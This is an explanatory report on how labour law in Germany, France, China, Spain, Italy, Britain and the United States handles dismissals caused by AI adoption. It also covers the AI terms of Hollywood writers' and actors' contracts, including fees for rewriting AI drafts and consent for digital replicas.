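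The minimums do not apply if the employer also introduces an entirely new work method or makes another major change beyond cutting staff. An employer that dismisses 50 people because an AI agent now does their work may therefore owe a social plan, even though 50 dismissals alone would be too few to require one.

According to ad-hoc-news, self-driving container trucks are expected to eliminate about 500 of 1,000 positions at the NTB terminal in Bremerhaven, and a social plan is mandatory.

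If an employer dismisses people without having tried to reach a reconciliation, they can claim compensation under section 113, usually up to 12 months' pay. Covington notes that it is controversial whether a works council can also get an injunction to stop the dismissals until the reconciliation talks end. An injunction would give the council more time to negotiate, but no veto over the result.

### The hearing before each dismissal

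The employer must also consult the works council before each dismissal. If it gives notice without doing so, the dismissal is void under section 102. The council normally has a week to object, and silence counts as consent.

The works council can object to a dismissal if, for example, the employer chose the wrong person or that person could do another job in the company after reasonable retraining. The employer can still dismiss the person, but if the council's objection was valid and the employee challenges the dismissal in court, the employee can demand to keep working after the notice period until the case ends. A court can release the employer from this duty if the case has little chance of success or the cost would be unreasonable.

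An objection can keep someone on the payroll for months, sometimes longer. It is most useful when the council can name a vacancy or a training course. A general complaint that AI should not replace people is not a valid ground under the Act.

### Employee seats on the supervisory board

Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees top managers. Employees generally elect a third of its members in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, shareholders can normally choose the chair, who has a tie-breaking vote.

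Employee board members can learn about an AI investment early, question the forecast savings and vote against it. Shareholders can usually outvote them, except in the coal and steel industries, which have stronger rules. A company with 400 employees does not have to give employees any board seats. The union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung warns in *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* that a planned EU company form, "EU Inc.", seriously threatens co-determination.

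### A call centre that plans to cut 100 of 400 jobs

Suppose a ten-year-old German company runs a single call centre with 400 employees and a works council. It wants an AI agent to answer simple calls and pass the others to staff, and it plans to dismiss 100 people.

1. Management tells the finance committee and the works council about the project before choosing a system. The works council brings in an AI expert, who finds that the agent struggles with billing disputes. The council argues that the company needs more staff than it has planned for.
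2. The agent records how employees handle the calls it passes on, so the company needs consent before it switches the agent on. The two sides disagree over individual performance scores. The conciliation board allows the system but bans the scores.
3. The council proposes shorter hours for everyone and retraining for 30 people. Management has to answer in writing, and rejects the shorter hours.
4. The 100 dismissals would affect a quarter of the staff, well above the 15% at which the council can insist on a social plan. The company must also try to agree on the cuts themselves. Because it has more than 300 employees, the council can bring in a consultant for these talks. They fail, and the company keeps its target of 100.
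5. The conciliation board imposes a social plan. Many such plans multiply years of service by monthly pay and a negotiated factor. With ten years, €3,000 and a factor of 0.5, the average payment would be €15,000, and the total €1.5 million.
6. The company consults the council on each of the 100 dismissals. The council objects to 20 because those employees could handle billing disputes after a short course. The company can still dismiss them, but those who sue may be able to stay until their cases end.

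The company must also notify the employment agency of the collective redundancy. If the company has done everything properly, the works council cannot make it keep all 100 jobs. The council can delay the agent's introduction and make the dismissals more expensive, and it may persuade the company to keep some of the 20.

The company might instead leave 100 posts empty as people resign. It would still have to consult on the AI agent and get consent for the monitoring. It would owe no severance to those who resigned and would hold no dismissal hearings.

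### What company agreements can add

An employer can promise more than the Act requires. Under Section 102(6), it can agree that every dismissal needs the works council's consent, with the conciliation board settling disputes. The employer is free to refuse such an agreement.

Many companies use a works agreement, a binding contract between the employer and the works council, to set general rules for AI. Neither side can force the other to sign a general AI agreement. The model agreement by Gehrmann and colleagues covers the introduction of new systems, training, working conditions, performance monitoring and dispute resolution. The Bavarian business association's model, vbw's *Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), uses the AI Act's definition of AI and covers all employees except senior executives. Such agreements can save the two sides from negotiating every new tool from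 scratch, but a procedure for introducing AI does not guarantee anyone's job.

Either side can normally end a works agreement with three months' notice. Rules on matters where the conciliation board can impose a decision, such as monitoring, then stay in force until the two sides replace them. A voluntary promise not to dismiss people does not automatically stay in force, so its duration and notice terms are very important.

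Unions can secure stronger promises than works councils because they can strike. Volkswagen and the union IG Metall reached a collective agreement in December 2024, after warning strikes. The company planned to cut more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030 through measures such as early retirement, and in return it ruled out compulsory redundancies until the end of that year. Workers gave up pay increases, and Volkswagen reduced its annual intake of apprentices from 1,400 to 600, starting in 2026.

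The agreement was a response to weak demand and high costs rather than AI, but the same terms could cover jobs lost to AI. They protected current employees from dismissal while allowing the company to shrink, and some of the harm fell on young people looking for an apprenticeship.

### France: consultation before use

The French works council is the *comité social et économique* (CSE). Management must consult it on new technology and before any important project that changes working conditions. The CSE can appoint an expert, and the employer pays 80% of the cost.

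France's works council, the CSE, has one month to give its opinion, or two with an expert. If it gives none by then, the law treats its opinion as negative, and the employer can proceed. The main risk for a French employer is starting before the CSE has given its opinion or the deadline has passed. A German works council with a right to consent has no such fixed deadline.

In January 2024, a French company presented its works council (CSE) with a plan for several applications that used AI. It began testing them without the consultation the CSE had repeatedly requested. The CSE went to court in Nanterre, near Paris, and Semaine sociale Lamy (2025) reports that management then opened a consultation. But the company kept using the tools during the consultation.

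On 14 February 2025, the court rejected the company's argument that it was only running a trial. According to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, some of the tools had been in use for several months, which the court considered a first implementation. The court suspended the project until the consultation was complete and, as Ogletree reports, imposed a financial penalty.

The ruling leaves unclear whether a very limited trial needs consultation, according to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*. Employers can argue for a genuine test first, since a CSE can say little about a tool that nobody has tried. But if staff come to depend on the tool during the trial, the CSE's opinion will come too late to change much.

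Later French rulings differed on whether employers had to consult. In July 2025, a court in Créteil suspended generative AI tools at a press group. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, this was the first ruling to rely expressly on the duty to consult about new technology. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* reports that in February 2026 a Paris court found that Microsoft's Copilot 365, a chat assistant that helps with some tasks, was not an important project and did not require consultation. A call centre that plans to replace a quarter of its staff could hardly use the Copilot ruling to avoid consultation, because its project would change working conditions.

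A lawsuit can delay a system even before a judge rules. In a separate case before the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026), CS Group France had presented two new software tools to its central works council for information only. The council sued in November 2025 to get a full consultation, and the company suspended the rollout pending the ruling.

France has a separate procedure for job cuts. If the 400-person call centre were in France, the company would have to prepare a job protection plan with measures such as redeployment and training. The CSE would have up to three months to give its opinions on 100 dismissals. The labour authority would also have to approve the plan. It checks the procedure and the support for workers, but it does not decide whether the company has a good economic reason to dismiss them.

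### The dispute over delay

German employers want limits on how long a works council can hold up a decision. In September 2026, Rainer Dulger, president of the employers' confederation BDA, called for faster procedures. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*, the BDA complains that works councils can greatly delay restructuring talks and effectively block the restructuring. Dulger argued that jobs are at risk when companies lose orders and fall behind on digital technology.

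The BDA wants deadlines for talks on major changes, after which employers could decide alone and works councils could review the decision. It also wants to let employers act provisionally in urgent cases, without the works council's consent or a ruling from the conciliation board. Deadlines alone would bring Germany closer to the French system. Letting employers act first would weaken the monitoring right much more, because staff might already be working with the software before the board ruled.

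IG Metall rejected the proposals the next day. In Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall*, union board member André Arenz says that works councils protect employees' health and stop managers from making decisions alone at workers' expense. He also argues that companies with co-determination are better prepared for the future. The union's guide for works councils, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, calls AI necessary to strengthen Germany's economy, so the union does not oppose the technology itself.

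As the employers say, the Act sets no fixed end date for these talks. The resulting delay gives a works council bargaining power, especially over job cuts that it cannot veto. A deadline that left an expert enough time to study the system would weaken that power less than giving employers the right to act first.

The government has taken up part of the employers' complaint. Covington reports that the coalition's July 2026 reform programme aims to make introducing AI easier and faster while respecting co-determination, and that employers and unions are expected to develop proposals. According to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026), the BDA and the union confederation DGB agreed in December on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities, but not on the role of co-determination.

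## When do courts reject AI as a reason for dismissal?

Courts tend to reject AI as a reason for dismissal when the employer still needs similar work done, or has made no serious attempt to find the employee another job. Chinese courts have gone further and treated the decision to adopt AI as the employer's business risk. But workers who win there usually get money rather than their old job back, and Chinese law allows mass layoffs after a major technological change. Courts in Spain, Italy, France and Britain accept technology as a possible reason for dismissal, then examine how the employer acted on it.

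### The Hangzhou case

In November 2022, a man identified only as Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou, eastern China, as a quality assurance supervisor earning 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. According to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, he matched users' questions with large language models and filtered out content that was illegal or violated privacy. The models later took over this work.

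The company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month, a 40% pay cut. He refused. In January 2025 the company dismissed him, citing restructuring and a reduced need for staff, and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation. Zhou wanted more and went to arbitration, which China normally requires before a lawsuit. The panel ruled the dismissal unlawful. The company sued in Hangzhou's Yuhang District Court and lost. It also lost its appeal to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case on 28 April 2026.

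The dispute depended on Article 40(3) of the National People's Congress' *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007). This provision lets an employer dismiss someone with 30 days' written notice, or an extra month's pay instead, if a major change in the objective circumstances on which the contract was based has made the contract impossible to perform. The employer must also have discussed amending the contract with the employee, without reaching agreement.

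The intermediate court rejected all of the company's arguments. It held that a "major change" typically means an event such as a relocation or a merger, and that adopting AI did not qualify. It also found that the company had not shown that Zhou's contract was impossible to perform, and that its offer of other work was not reasonable because it came with a 40% pay cut. The court added that the company's grounds were not "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties" (quoted in Swezey, 2026, *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds*).

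*Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal* (Wang, 2026) reports that the court ordered the company to pay Zhou more than 260,000 yuan. That is more than twice what his salary and length of service seem to justify. Severance in China is one month's pay for each year of service, plus half a month for a remainder of less than six months, and an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double. Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month and had worked for the company for a little over two years, which gives 62,500 yuan, or 125,000 when doubled. Perhaps bonuses raised his average pay, or the company had agreed to count earlier service.

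It is also unclear whether Zhou had already received the 311,695 yuan. If so, the 260,000 yuan may have been in addition to it. Otherwise, he litigated for more than a year and won less than the company first offered.

### Why adopting AI is not an "objective" change

The Hangzhou court followed reasoning that an arbitration panel in Beijing had already set out. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) summarises the Beijing case. The employee, Liu, had collected map data by hand for one company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection with AI and abolished his department, and late that year it dismissed him under Article 40(3). He won in arbitration and in two courts. Beijing's labour authority published the case on 26 December 2025.

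Beijing's official guidance defines a major change as one that the parties could not have foreseen when they signed the contract, and that makes its main terms impossible to carry out or so costly that enforcing them would be plainly unfair. 环球网's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇*, a Chinese news report on the case, lists the standard examples: natural disasters, and relocations or shutdowns that a change in law or policy forces on a company. The panel reasoned that these events are unforeseeable and outside the employer's control. Liu's employer had chosen AI to stay competitive, so the panel saw the dismissal as an attempt to shift an ordinary business risk onto him.

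The argument that the change was foreseeable is stronger for Zhou than for Liu. Zhou took a job checking language models in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither side could have been very surprised when the models improved. Liu was hired in 2009, when few mapping companies would have predicted that AI could do his work. The panel could call the change in his case foreseeable only by assuming that every employer should expect technological progress in general.

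It is also hard to separate a company's choices from outside events. Companies usually choose to merge and often to relocate, yet the Hangzhou court gave both as typical examples of a major change. Beijing's guidance avoids this problem for relocations by counting only those that law or policy forces on the company. An employer could also argue that adopting AI is hardly voluntary once its competitors have cut their prices.

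The better defence of these rulings is about who should bear the cost. The employer, unlike the employee, decides when to adopt the technology, keeps the savings and can plan for the staff it will no longer need. On this view, the courts care less about whether AI was avoidable than about whether the employer should keep the savings while paying only ordinary severance.

### Later rulings from Guangzhou and Yantai

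Two more rulings have become public since April 2026. In June, the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court released the case of Wei, a graphic designer who had worked for a technology company for more than three years. The company introduced an AI drawing tool, abolished the basic design post and created one for designers who handle whole projects. It discussed only compensation for leaving with Wei, then paid about 41,000 yuan in severance and notice pay.

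Wei lost in arbitration, but a district court reversed the decision and ordered the company to pay about 35,000 yuan more, and the intermediate court agreed. The company claimed in court that it had orally offered Wei another design job, but it had no evidence. The claim also hurt its case, because an employer that could offer Wei such a job evidently still needed designers. 中国网's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026), a reprint from China Youth Daily, reports that Wei would have accepted the job.

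Chen Shiyuan, the judge responsible for the appeal, left open the possibility that AI could justify dismissal in some cases. *岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了* (赵, 陈 and 张, 2026) reports Chen's view that a court has to look at the particular industry and post. AI could count as a major change if its takeover of the work had become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The court should also ask whether the post's function has permanently disappeared, and whether training or a transfer could keep the contract going.

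An employer could conceivably meet this demanding test, though Wei's fell far short. A company might meet it if, for example, it employed a single specialist whose entire product disappeared from the market within months because customers could now make it themselves with AI.

The latest of these cases, from Yantai, concerns a cashier named Kang. 水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026) reported on 21 November that Kang had joined the company in 2015 and had an open-ended contract. In September 2024 the company told Kang that a smart finance system made the post unnecessary and that Kang was not suited to any of its vacancies.

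The Yantai court found that the company's contracts and resolutions showed how it had decided to change its operations, but did not prove that the new system directly and necessarily led to the loss of Kang's post. Other people in the finance department were still working as before. The company had also assessed Kang as unsuitable before the talks began, and said during them that it would not pursue a transfer. The court concluded that the company had been negotiating Kang's exit, not a change to the contract. The company's own trade union had objected in writing. The court awarded Kang a further 78,000 yuan.

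None of the four employers proved that it had made a fair offer of other work. Zhou's employer offered him a job at 60% of his pay, and the others could not show that they had seriously discussed alternatives. A company would have a better case if it had retrained the employee and offered a similar job at similar pay, and the employee had refused. It would still have to persuade the court that its own decision to adopt AI was a major change in objective circumstances, and it would probably fail under the Beijing panel's reasoning.

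### Does China ban AI layoffs?

Article 41 of China's Labour Contract Law allows mass layoffs after "major technological innovation" if the company still needs to cut staff after amending employees' contracts. News reports of the Hangzhou ruling wrongly gave the impression of a general ban. Swezey's headline, for example, was that Chinese firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds.

Article 41 applies when a company needs to cut at least 20 people or at least 10% of its workforce. Suppose the customer-service company with 200 employees were in China and wanted to dismiss 30 of them because of its AI agent. It would first have to offer changes to their contracts, such as transfers to other work. If it still had too many people, it would have to explain the situation to the union or the whole staff 30 days in advance and listen to their views. It would then have to report its plan to the local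 labour authority, but would not need the authority's approval.

The company would have to give priority to keeping employees with open-ended or long fixed-term contracts, and those who are their household's only earner and support a child or an elderly relative. Article 42 bars it from laying off several groups, including pregnant employees, people within a set period of sick leave, and those with 15 years' service who are less than five years from retirement. If the company hired again within six months, it would have to tell the people it had laid off and prefer them over equally suitable applicants.

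On paper, Chinese law makes it easier to dismiss 30 people because of AI than to dismiss ten. If the company met all the requirements, it could dismiss the 30 under Article 41 with single severance. If it wanted to dismiss only ten people, 5% of its staff, it couldn't use Article 41, and under the recent rulings it probably couldn't use Article 40(3) either.

Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, thinks this follows from the structure of the statute. In an interview with 周 (2026), in *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？*, Shen points out that the law lists technological innovation as a reason for mass layoffs but not for dismissing one person. Shen therefore places replacing people with AI under Article 41. This makes some sense, because mass layoffs come with procedures that an employee dismissed individually does not have.

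Few companies seem to use that route for AI. Yu Yue, a Beijing lawyer quoted in the same article, blames unclear standards, strict procedures and high costs. Nobody has settled how much a company must change before its technological innovation counts as "major". An AI assistant that drafts emails would presumably not be enough, but an agent that takes over most of a department's work might be.

### What the published cases can and cannot do

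The rulings also have less legal force than a precedent in Britain or the United States. China's Supreme People's Court designates some decisions as guiding cases, which lower courts are supposed to follow in similar disputes. The four AI rulings are instead what Chinese authorities call "typical cases", published locally by three city courts and Beijing's labour authority. They show judges, arbitrators and employers what the publishing body considers correct, but a court in another province can reason differently.

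The arbitrators in Wei's case reasoned differently and sided with the employer. Typical cases are not binding, but they can still change behaviour. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, says in The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) that people are far more willing to go to court now that they have a model to point to. Companies' lawyers will probably also advise them to settle, since all four published cases ended in the employee's favour.

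The cost of an unlawful dismissal depends mostly on length of service. Liu had worked for more than 15 years, so double severance would be at least 31 months' pay, unless the statutory cap for high earners applied. Wei's monthly wage was probably a little over 8,000 yuan, judging by the notice pay, so the extra 35,000 yuan was little more than four months' pay. That amount is unlikely to deter a company from dismissing a designer if an AI tool lets it do without one for years.

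Under Article 48, an unlawfully dismissed employee may demand that the contract continue, and the employer must comply unless this is no longer possible. All four workers asked for compensation instead. An employer that had abolished the post would no doubt argue that the contract could not continue, but a court might not accept this if it had just found, in judging the dismissal, that the contract could continue.

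Employers also have several lawful ways to reduce staff without relying on Article 40(3) or Article 41:

- They can agree a departure with the employee under Article 36. If the employer proposed it, the employee is entitled to ordinary severance, and can bargain for more.
- They can let a fixed-term contract run out, usually with severance. This works less well for long-serving staff, since an employee who has completed two fixed terms in a row can normally insist on an open-ended contract.
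- They can leave posts empty when people resign, or move employees to other work on reasonable terms.

The legal analyst Zhang Ying, writing for 虎嗅网's *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026), warns that employers can also cite poor performance or a reorganisation instead of AI, in which case the court mainly checks whether they followed the correct procedure. Zhang also describes a team of ten whose work shrinks until three people can do it. Because the post still exists, it is hard to show that AI replaced any particular one of the seven who left.

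### The October 2026 guidelines

On 23 October 2026, China's central government published guidelines on AI and employment that set out 18 tasks in six areas. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists job creation, training, social security and measures to reduce displacement among them. The guidelines do not amend the Labour Contract Law.

The guidelines' provisions on displacement apply before anyone loses a job. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), the government wants AI to go first to sectors with labour shortages or dangerous conditions, and wants officials to manage the scope and pace of adoption carefully in labour-intensive industries. The government also encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers early and help them move to other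 jobs. Officials should assess the employment risk when they review certain projects that could eliminate many jobs.

Zhang notes that the text creates no binding duty for employers. It does not define what counts as a large effect on employment, set out a method for the assessment or provide any penalty. In March, Ma Yide, a member of the national legislature, had proposed a stricter rule that would require companies to submit an employment impact report to regulators before replacing workers with AI on a large scale. The assessment in the guidelines could develop into such a rule, but for now a company that skips the buffer period risks little more than official disapproval.

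Retraining also has practical limits. The online retailer JD.com plans to train 700,000 manual workers for new roles, but Zhang reports that the company expects robot maintenance to absorb only about 10,000 people. Courts can require an employer to look for other work for its employees, but there may be far too little available.

### Spain and Italy

Spain's Workers' Statute allows employers to dismiss someone for economic, technical, organisational or production reasons, and technical reasons include changes in the tools of production. The employee receives 20 days' pay per year of service, up to 12 months' pay. If a court finds the dismissal unfair, the employer can usually choose between taking the employee back and paying 33 days' pay per year of service, up to 24 months' pay. For someone with ten years' service, this raises the compensation from 200 days' pay to 330.

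A labour court in Las Palmas, in the Canary Islands, rejected automation as a reason for dismissal in September 2019. A tourism company had introduced a software robot to chase unpaid bills and dismissed an office clerk who did that work. The judge found the dismissal unfair, objecting that the company had argued as if employees' social rights were an obstacle to better returns. A program takes no holidays or sick leave and has no maximum working week, so it would nearly always be cheaper than an employee.

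The Las Palmas ruling resembles the Chinese ones but is harder to reconcile with the statute. Spain's legislature listed technical change as a valid reason for dismissal, and that provision would have no effect if courts never accepted it. The ruling is also a first-instance decision and does not bind other courts. A more cautious judge could reach the same result by finding that the dismissal was disproportionate to the change, for instance because the software did only a small part of the clerk's job.

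If a job survives but requires new skills, Spanish law requires the employer to offer training first, and then to wait at least two months before dismissing the employee for failing to adapt. These protections should cover a clerk who now has to supervise the robot, but may not cover one whose whole post has gone.

Italian employers can dismiss someone for reasons related to production or the organisation of work. Since 2016, Italy's highest court has held that greater efficiency or profit can be enough, so the company does not have to be in financial trouble. The employer must still show that the reorganisation really happened and led to the dismissal. It must also show that it had no other suitable post for the employee, a duty Italian lawyers call *repêchage*.

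In November 2025 a Rome court upheld a dismissal in which AI played a part. Italian lawyers reported that a cybersecurity company in financial difficulty had cut back to its core business and dismissed a graphic designer, whose remaining tasks colleagues could do using AI tools. The court accepted that the reorganisation was genuine and that the company had no other position for the designer.

Wei, who won in Guangzhou, was also a graphic designer, but Wei's employer was still filling design posts. The Rome company was giving up most of its design work and was short of money, so the Rome ruling only weakly supports the idea that an Italian employer may dismiss someone merely because AI is cheaper. The 2016 case law better supports that idea, as long as the employer has looked for another post for the employee.

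French law accepts technological change as an economic reason for dismissal, even if the company is doing well. Before dismissing anyone, the employer must try to adapt the employee's skills and look for another post within the company or its group in France. If it has not done so, a court can award damages. A statutory scale normally limits these to between one and 20 months' pay, depending on length of service. German employers must likewise consider suitable vacancies, in addition to the works council hearing.

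### Britain and the United States

In British law, replacing employees with AI is usually a straightforward case of redundancy. An employee is redundant if the business needs fewer people to do a particular kind of work, whatever the cause. Employment tribunals, the courts that hear these claims, ask whether the employer really needed fewer people and whether it acted reasonably in dismissing the employee. They do not normally examine whether it was right to automate.

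A reasonable employer warns and consults employees, chooses among them fairly and looks for suitable alternative work. If Zhou had worked in Britain, a tribunal would have accepted that AI could reduce the need for quality checkers. It might still have found the dismissal unfair if the company had offered a large pay cut without negotiation while a better vacancy was open. An employee who unreasonably refuses a suitable job loses statutory redundancy pay, but few tribunals would expect someone to accept a 40% cut.

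The Employment Rights Act 2025 will make unfair dismissal claims more valuable. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, expects that from January 2027 employees will qualify for protection after six months instead of two years, and compensation will no longer be capped. The main award is currently capped at a year's pay or £123,543, whichever is lower. These changes matter most to recent recruits and to highly paid staff, such as programmers and lawyers, whose work AI agents increasingly do. Employees will still need two years' service to qualify for statutory redundancy pay.

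Even without the cap, some redundancy claims will be small, because a tribunal compensates employees for losses caused by the unfairness. If a proper consultation would have delayed the dismissal by only a month, the award for lost earnings may be a month's pay. The new rules therefore give employers a much stronger reason to follow a fair procedure than to keep the post.

From the same month, the Act will also make it generally unfair to dismiss someone for rejecting a pay cut, unless the company is in serious financial difficulty. This would cover an employer that kept Zhou's job but wanted to pay less for it. If AI had removed the job itself, the employer could argue that the reason for dismissal was redundancy, and the tribunal would have to decide whether that was true.

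Under at-will employment, American courts do not decide whether AI is a good enough reason for dismissal. The employer does not have to prove that the job no longer exists or offer the worker another one. The facts that won Zhou's case in Hangzhou would give him no claim in most of the United States unless the real reason for his dismissal was unlawful or a contract gave him more protection.

| Country and route | Is AI an acceptable reason? | Must the employer offer other work? | Usual remedy if the employer breaks the rules |
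|---|---|---|---|
| China, individual dismissal (Article 40(3)) | Courts have rejected it in the published cases; Guangzhou leaves a narrow opening | Must genuinely discuss changes to the contract | Double severance; the employee can ask for the job back |
| China, mass layoff (Article 41) | Yes, if the technological change is major | Must amend contracts first where this avoids job cuts | Double severance; the employee can ask for the job back |
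| Spain | Yes, as a technical or organisational reason, though a Las Palmas court rejected it in 2019 | No general duty; training first if the job remains but changes | Employer usually chooses between reinstatement and 33 days' pay per year of service |
| Italy | Yes, if the reorganisation is genuine and caused the dismissal | Yes, if a suitable post exists | Compensation; reinstatement in some cases where the stated reason was false |
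| France | Yes, as technological change | Yes, within the company and its group in France | Damages, normally within a statutory scale |
| Great Britain | Yes, if the business needs fewer people for that work | Must make a reasonable search for alternatives | Compensation, without the present caps from January 2027; reinstatement is rare |
| United States, at-will | The employer needs no reason | No | None, unless the dismissal breaches a contract or another law |

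## What did Hollywood's writers and actors secure in their contracts?

A Hollywood studio that gives a writer an AI draft must pay as if the writer had started from nothing, so studios save little on writers' fees by using AI drafts. Studios also need actors' consent to make digital copies of them, and must pay them for those copies. The actors' union won a right to bargain over AI-generated characters that would take actors' roles, but neither union won a ban on AI.

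The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming services. In 2023 the WGA went on strike for 148 days and SAG-AFTRA for 118. AI was a central issue in both strikes.

Most writers and actors work from project to project, so a limit on dismissal would do little for them. A studio that wants fewer writers can hire fewer for its next film. Writers' and actors' contracts therefore mostly regulate what a studio must pay and, for television series, how many writers it must hire.

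### What the writers' contract says about AI

WGA (2023) sets out the AI terms in Article 72 of its agreement with the studios. The article deals mainly with generative AI, programs such as ChatGPT that learn patterns from data and produce content. It classifies older visual-effects software and programs for "operational and analytical functions" separately as traditional AI.

Under Paragraph B, neither kind of AI is a writer, because neither is a person. A program's output is therefore not "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and stories that studios pay writers for. A studio cannot give a program a writing credit or count it towards the number of writers the studio must hire.

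Paragraph C covers a studio that gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells the writer to base a script on it. The studio must disclose that AI produced the text. It also may not treat the text as any of the following:

- Assigned material, which would lower the writer's fee because part of the work already existed.
- Source material, such as a novel, which would make the writer an adapter for the purposes of credit.
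- A reason to deny the writer separated rights. These are rights that the author of an original story keeps, including payments for sequels.

Paragraph E bars a studio from requiring a writer to use a program that generates text. The studio can still require other programs, such as a plagiarism checker. Writers may use AI if the studio consents and they follow its policies. The resulting script counts as the writer's own work and earns full pay, so the writer benefits from any time saved. A studio may well refuse, because US copyright law protects only human authorship and a script written largely by AI could be hard to protect.

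Studios can probably get around the ban on compulsory AI use more easily than the pay rules. A studio cannot require a writer to use ChatGPT, but it can hire another writer who offers to use it, and the writer who lost the job will seldom know why.

### A writer hired to rewrite an AI draft

Suppose a studio has a program write a complete screenplay for a film that will cost at least $5 million, then hires a writer to rewrite it. Article 72 works through almost exactly this case. WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) gives the lowest fees that the studio may pay until 1 May 2027:

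| The writer's job | Minimum fee |
|---|---|
| Rewrite another writer's screenplay | $46,152 |
| Replace nearly all of another writer's screenplay, under a contract for a "page-one rewrite" | $57,500 |
| Rewrite an AI screenplay | $126,899 |
| Write an original screenplay without an AI draft | $126,899 |

A studio that gives a writer an AI draft owes the writer $103,822 for a screenplay, plus $23,077 because the draft does not count as assigned material. The total of $126,899 is exactly the minimum for an original screenplay, so using the AI draft does not reduce that fee. If the draft counted as a screenplay, the studio would owe the writer $46,152.

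According to the WGA's guidance page, *Artificial Intelligence*, the studio must treat this person as the first writer of the screenplay. The studio then probably owes the writer a second job too, because a studio that hires someone for a first draft at up to 225% of the minimum must also hire them for a rewrite, which costs at least $46,152 more.

If the studio later brings in another writer to revise the script, that writer gets the ordinary rewrite fee, because a human-written screenplay now exists. The first writer's version counts when the guild decides the credits. A credit can be worth a lot of money, since a film's credited writers share 1.2% of the distributor's receipts from television and streaming.

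The same applies to television. If a studio supplies an AI story for a one-hour prime-time network drama and asks for a script, it must pay for both the story and the script. The minimum for both is $47,460, compared with $31,225 for the script alone.

These are only minimum fees, so the rule protects well-paid writers less. A studio that might have offered an established writer $500,000 for an original screenplay could now offer $300,000 on the grounds that an AI draft exists. The rule's effect on writers paid weekly is also less clear. Both of the contract's examples involve flat fees, whereas the weekly minimum of $7,511 is the same whatever material the studio supplies. A studio that needed only two weeks of revisions to an AI draft might try to pay for just those two weeks.

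### How many writers a series must have

Article 72 affects the price of a script but does not require a studio to hire a particular number of writers. Other parts of the 2023 contract set staffing requirements for television series. These protect the writers' room, the group that plans and writes a season under a lead writer called the showrunner.

Once a season has the go-ahead, the studio must hire at least three writers for up to six episodes, five for seven to 12, and six for 13 or more (WGA, 2023). According to WGA's *The Campaign*, these writers must get at least 20 weeks' work, or work for as long as the writers' room lasts if that is shorter. Writers in rooms that develop a series before the go-ahead are guaranteed ten weeks.

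A ten-episode series therefore needs five writers, even if a program could draft every episode. This rule is the closest the writers came to reserving work for people. The guild can also check it easily by counting writers and episodes, without having to find out how anyone wrote the scripts.

The main exception allows one writer to write a whole season alone. Few writers could do so quickly before generative AI, but one who uses it with the studio's consent might finish ten episodes in the time that two or three used to take. The studio would still owe the minimum fee for each script, but it would employ one writer instead of five.

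The staffing rules responded to streaming services' small writers' rooms, a problem that predated ChatGPT. The guild extended them slightly in 2026. Some series already had to keep two writers besides the showrunner during filming. From January 2027, that requirement will also cover pay-television and high-budget streaming series whose writers' room overlaps with filming by up to three weeks, according to the guild's summary of the new deal (WGA).

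### The 2026 agreement and training on scripts

The current writers' agreement runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, a year longer than usual. WGA (2026) reports that 90.38% of voters approved it, by 4,282 votes to 456. The agreement keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and adds one about training AI on writers' scripts.

In 2023 the guild demanded that studios not use scripts covered by the contract to train AI, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. It did not win this ban. Article 72 instead leaves the guild and some writers free to argue that such training infringes rights the writers have kept.

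Under the new paragraph in WGA (2026), a studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system. If the guild asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". A studio could therefore comply without paying writers anything.

The duty to give notice is also narrow. It applies only when an unaffiliated company pays the studio to license scripts and uses them to train a publicly available system that creates new material. A studio that trains its own private model does not have to give notice. Each studio must, on request, hold talks on AI with the guild at least twice a year. The guild can ask about private models then, but the talks may be confidential.

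Notice could still be useful, because if the guild learns what an AI developer paid for a studio's scripts, it can bargain over that sum, now or in 2030.

The clause does not cover developers that take scripts without a licence. The guild is fighting that practice outside the contract. In December 2024, the guild wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, urging them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. In October 2026, it filed briefs supporting The New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

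The actors' and directors' 2026 contracts also require notice of AI training licences. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) reports that the directors, unlike the writers, won an employer-funded programme to help them adapt to AI. This is a form of retraining, but it does not guarantee any director a job.

### Digital replicas of actors

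A digital replica is a computer-generated copy of an actor's voice or likeness, which a studio can use to create a performance the actor never gave. Since 2023, studios have generally needed the actor's consent to make and use one. If a studio makes a replica of an actor it has hired for a film and uses the replica in a new scene, it generally pays the actor for the days they would have worked on that scene.

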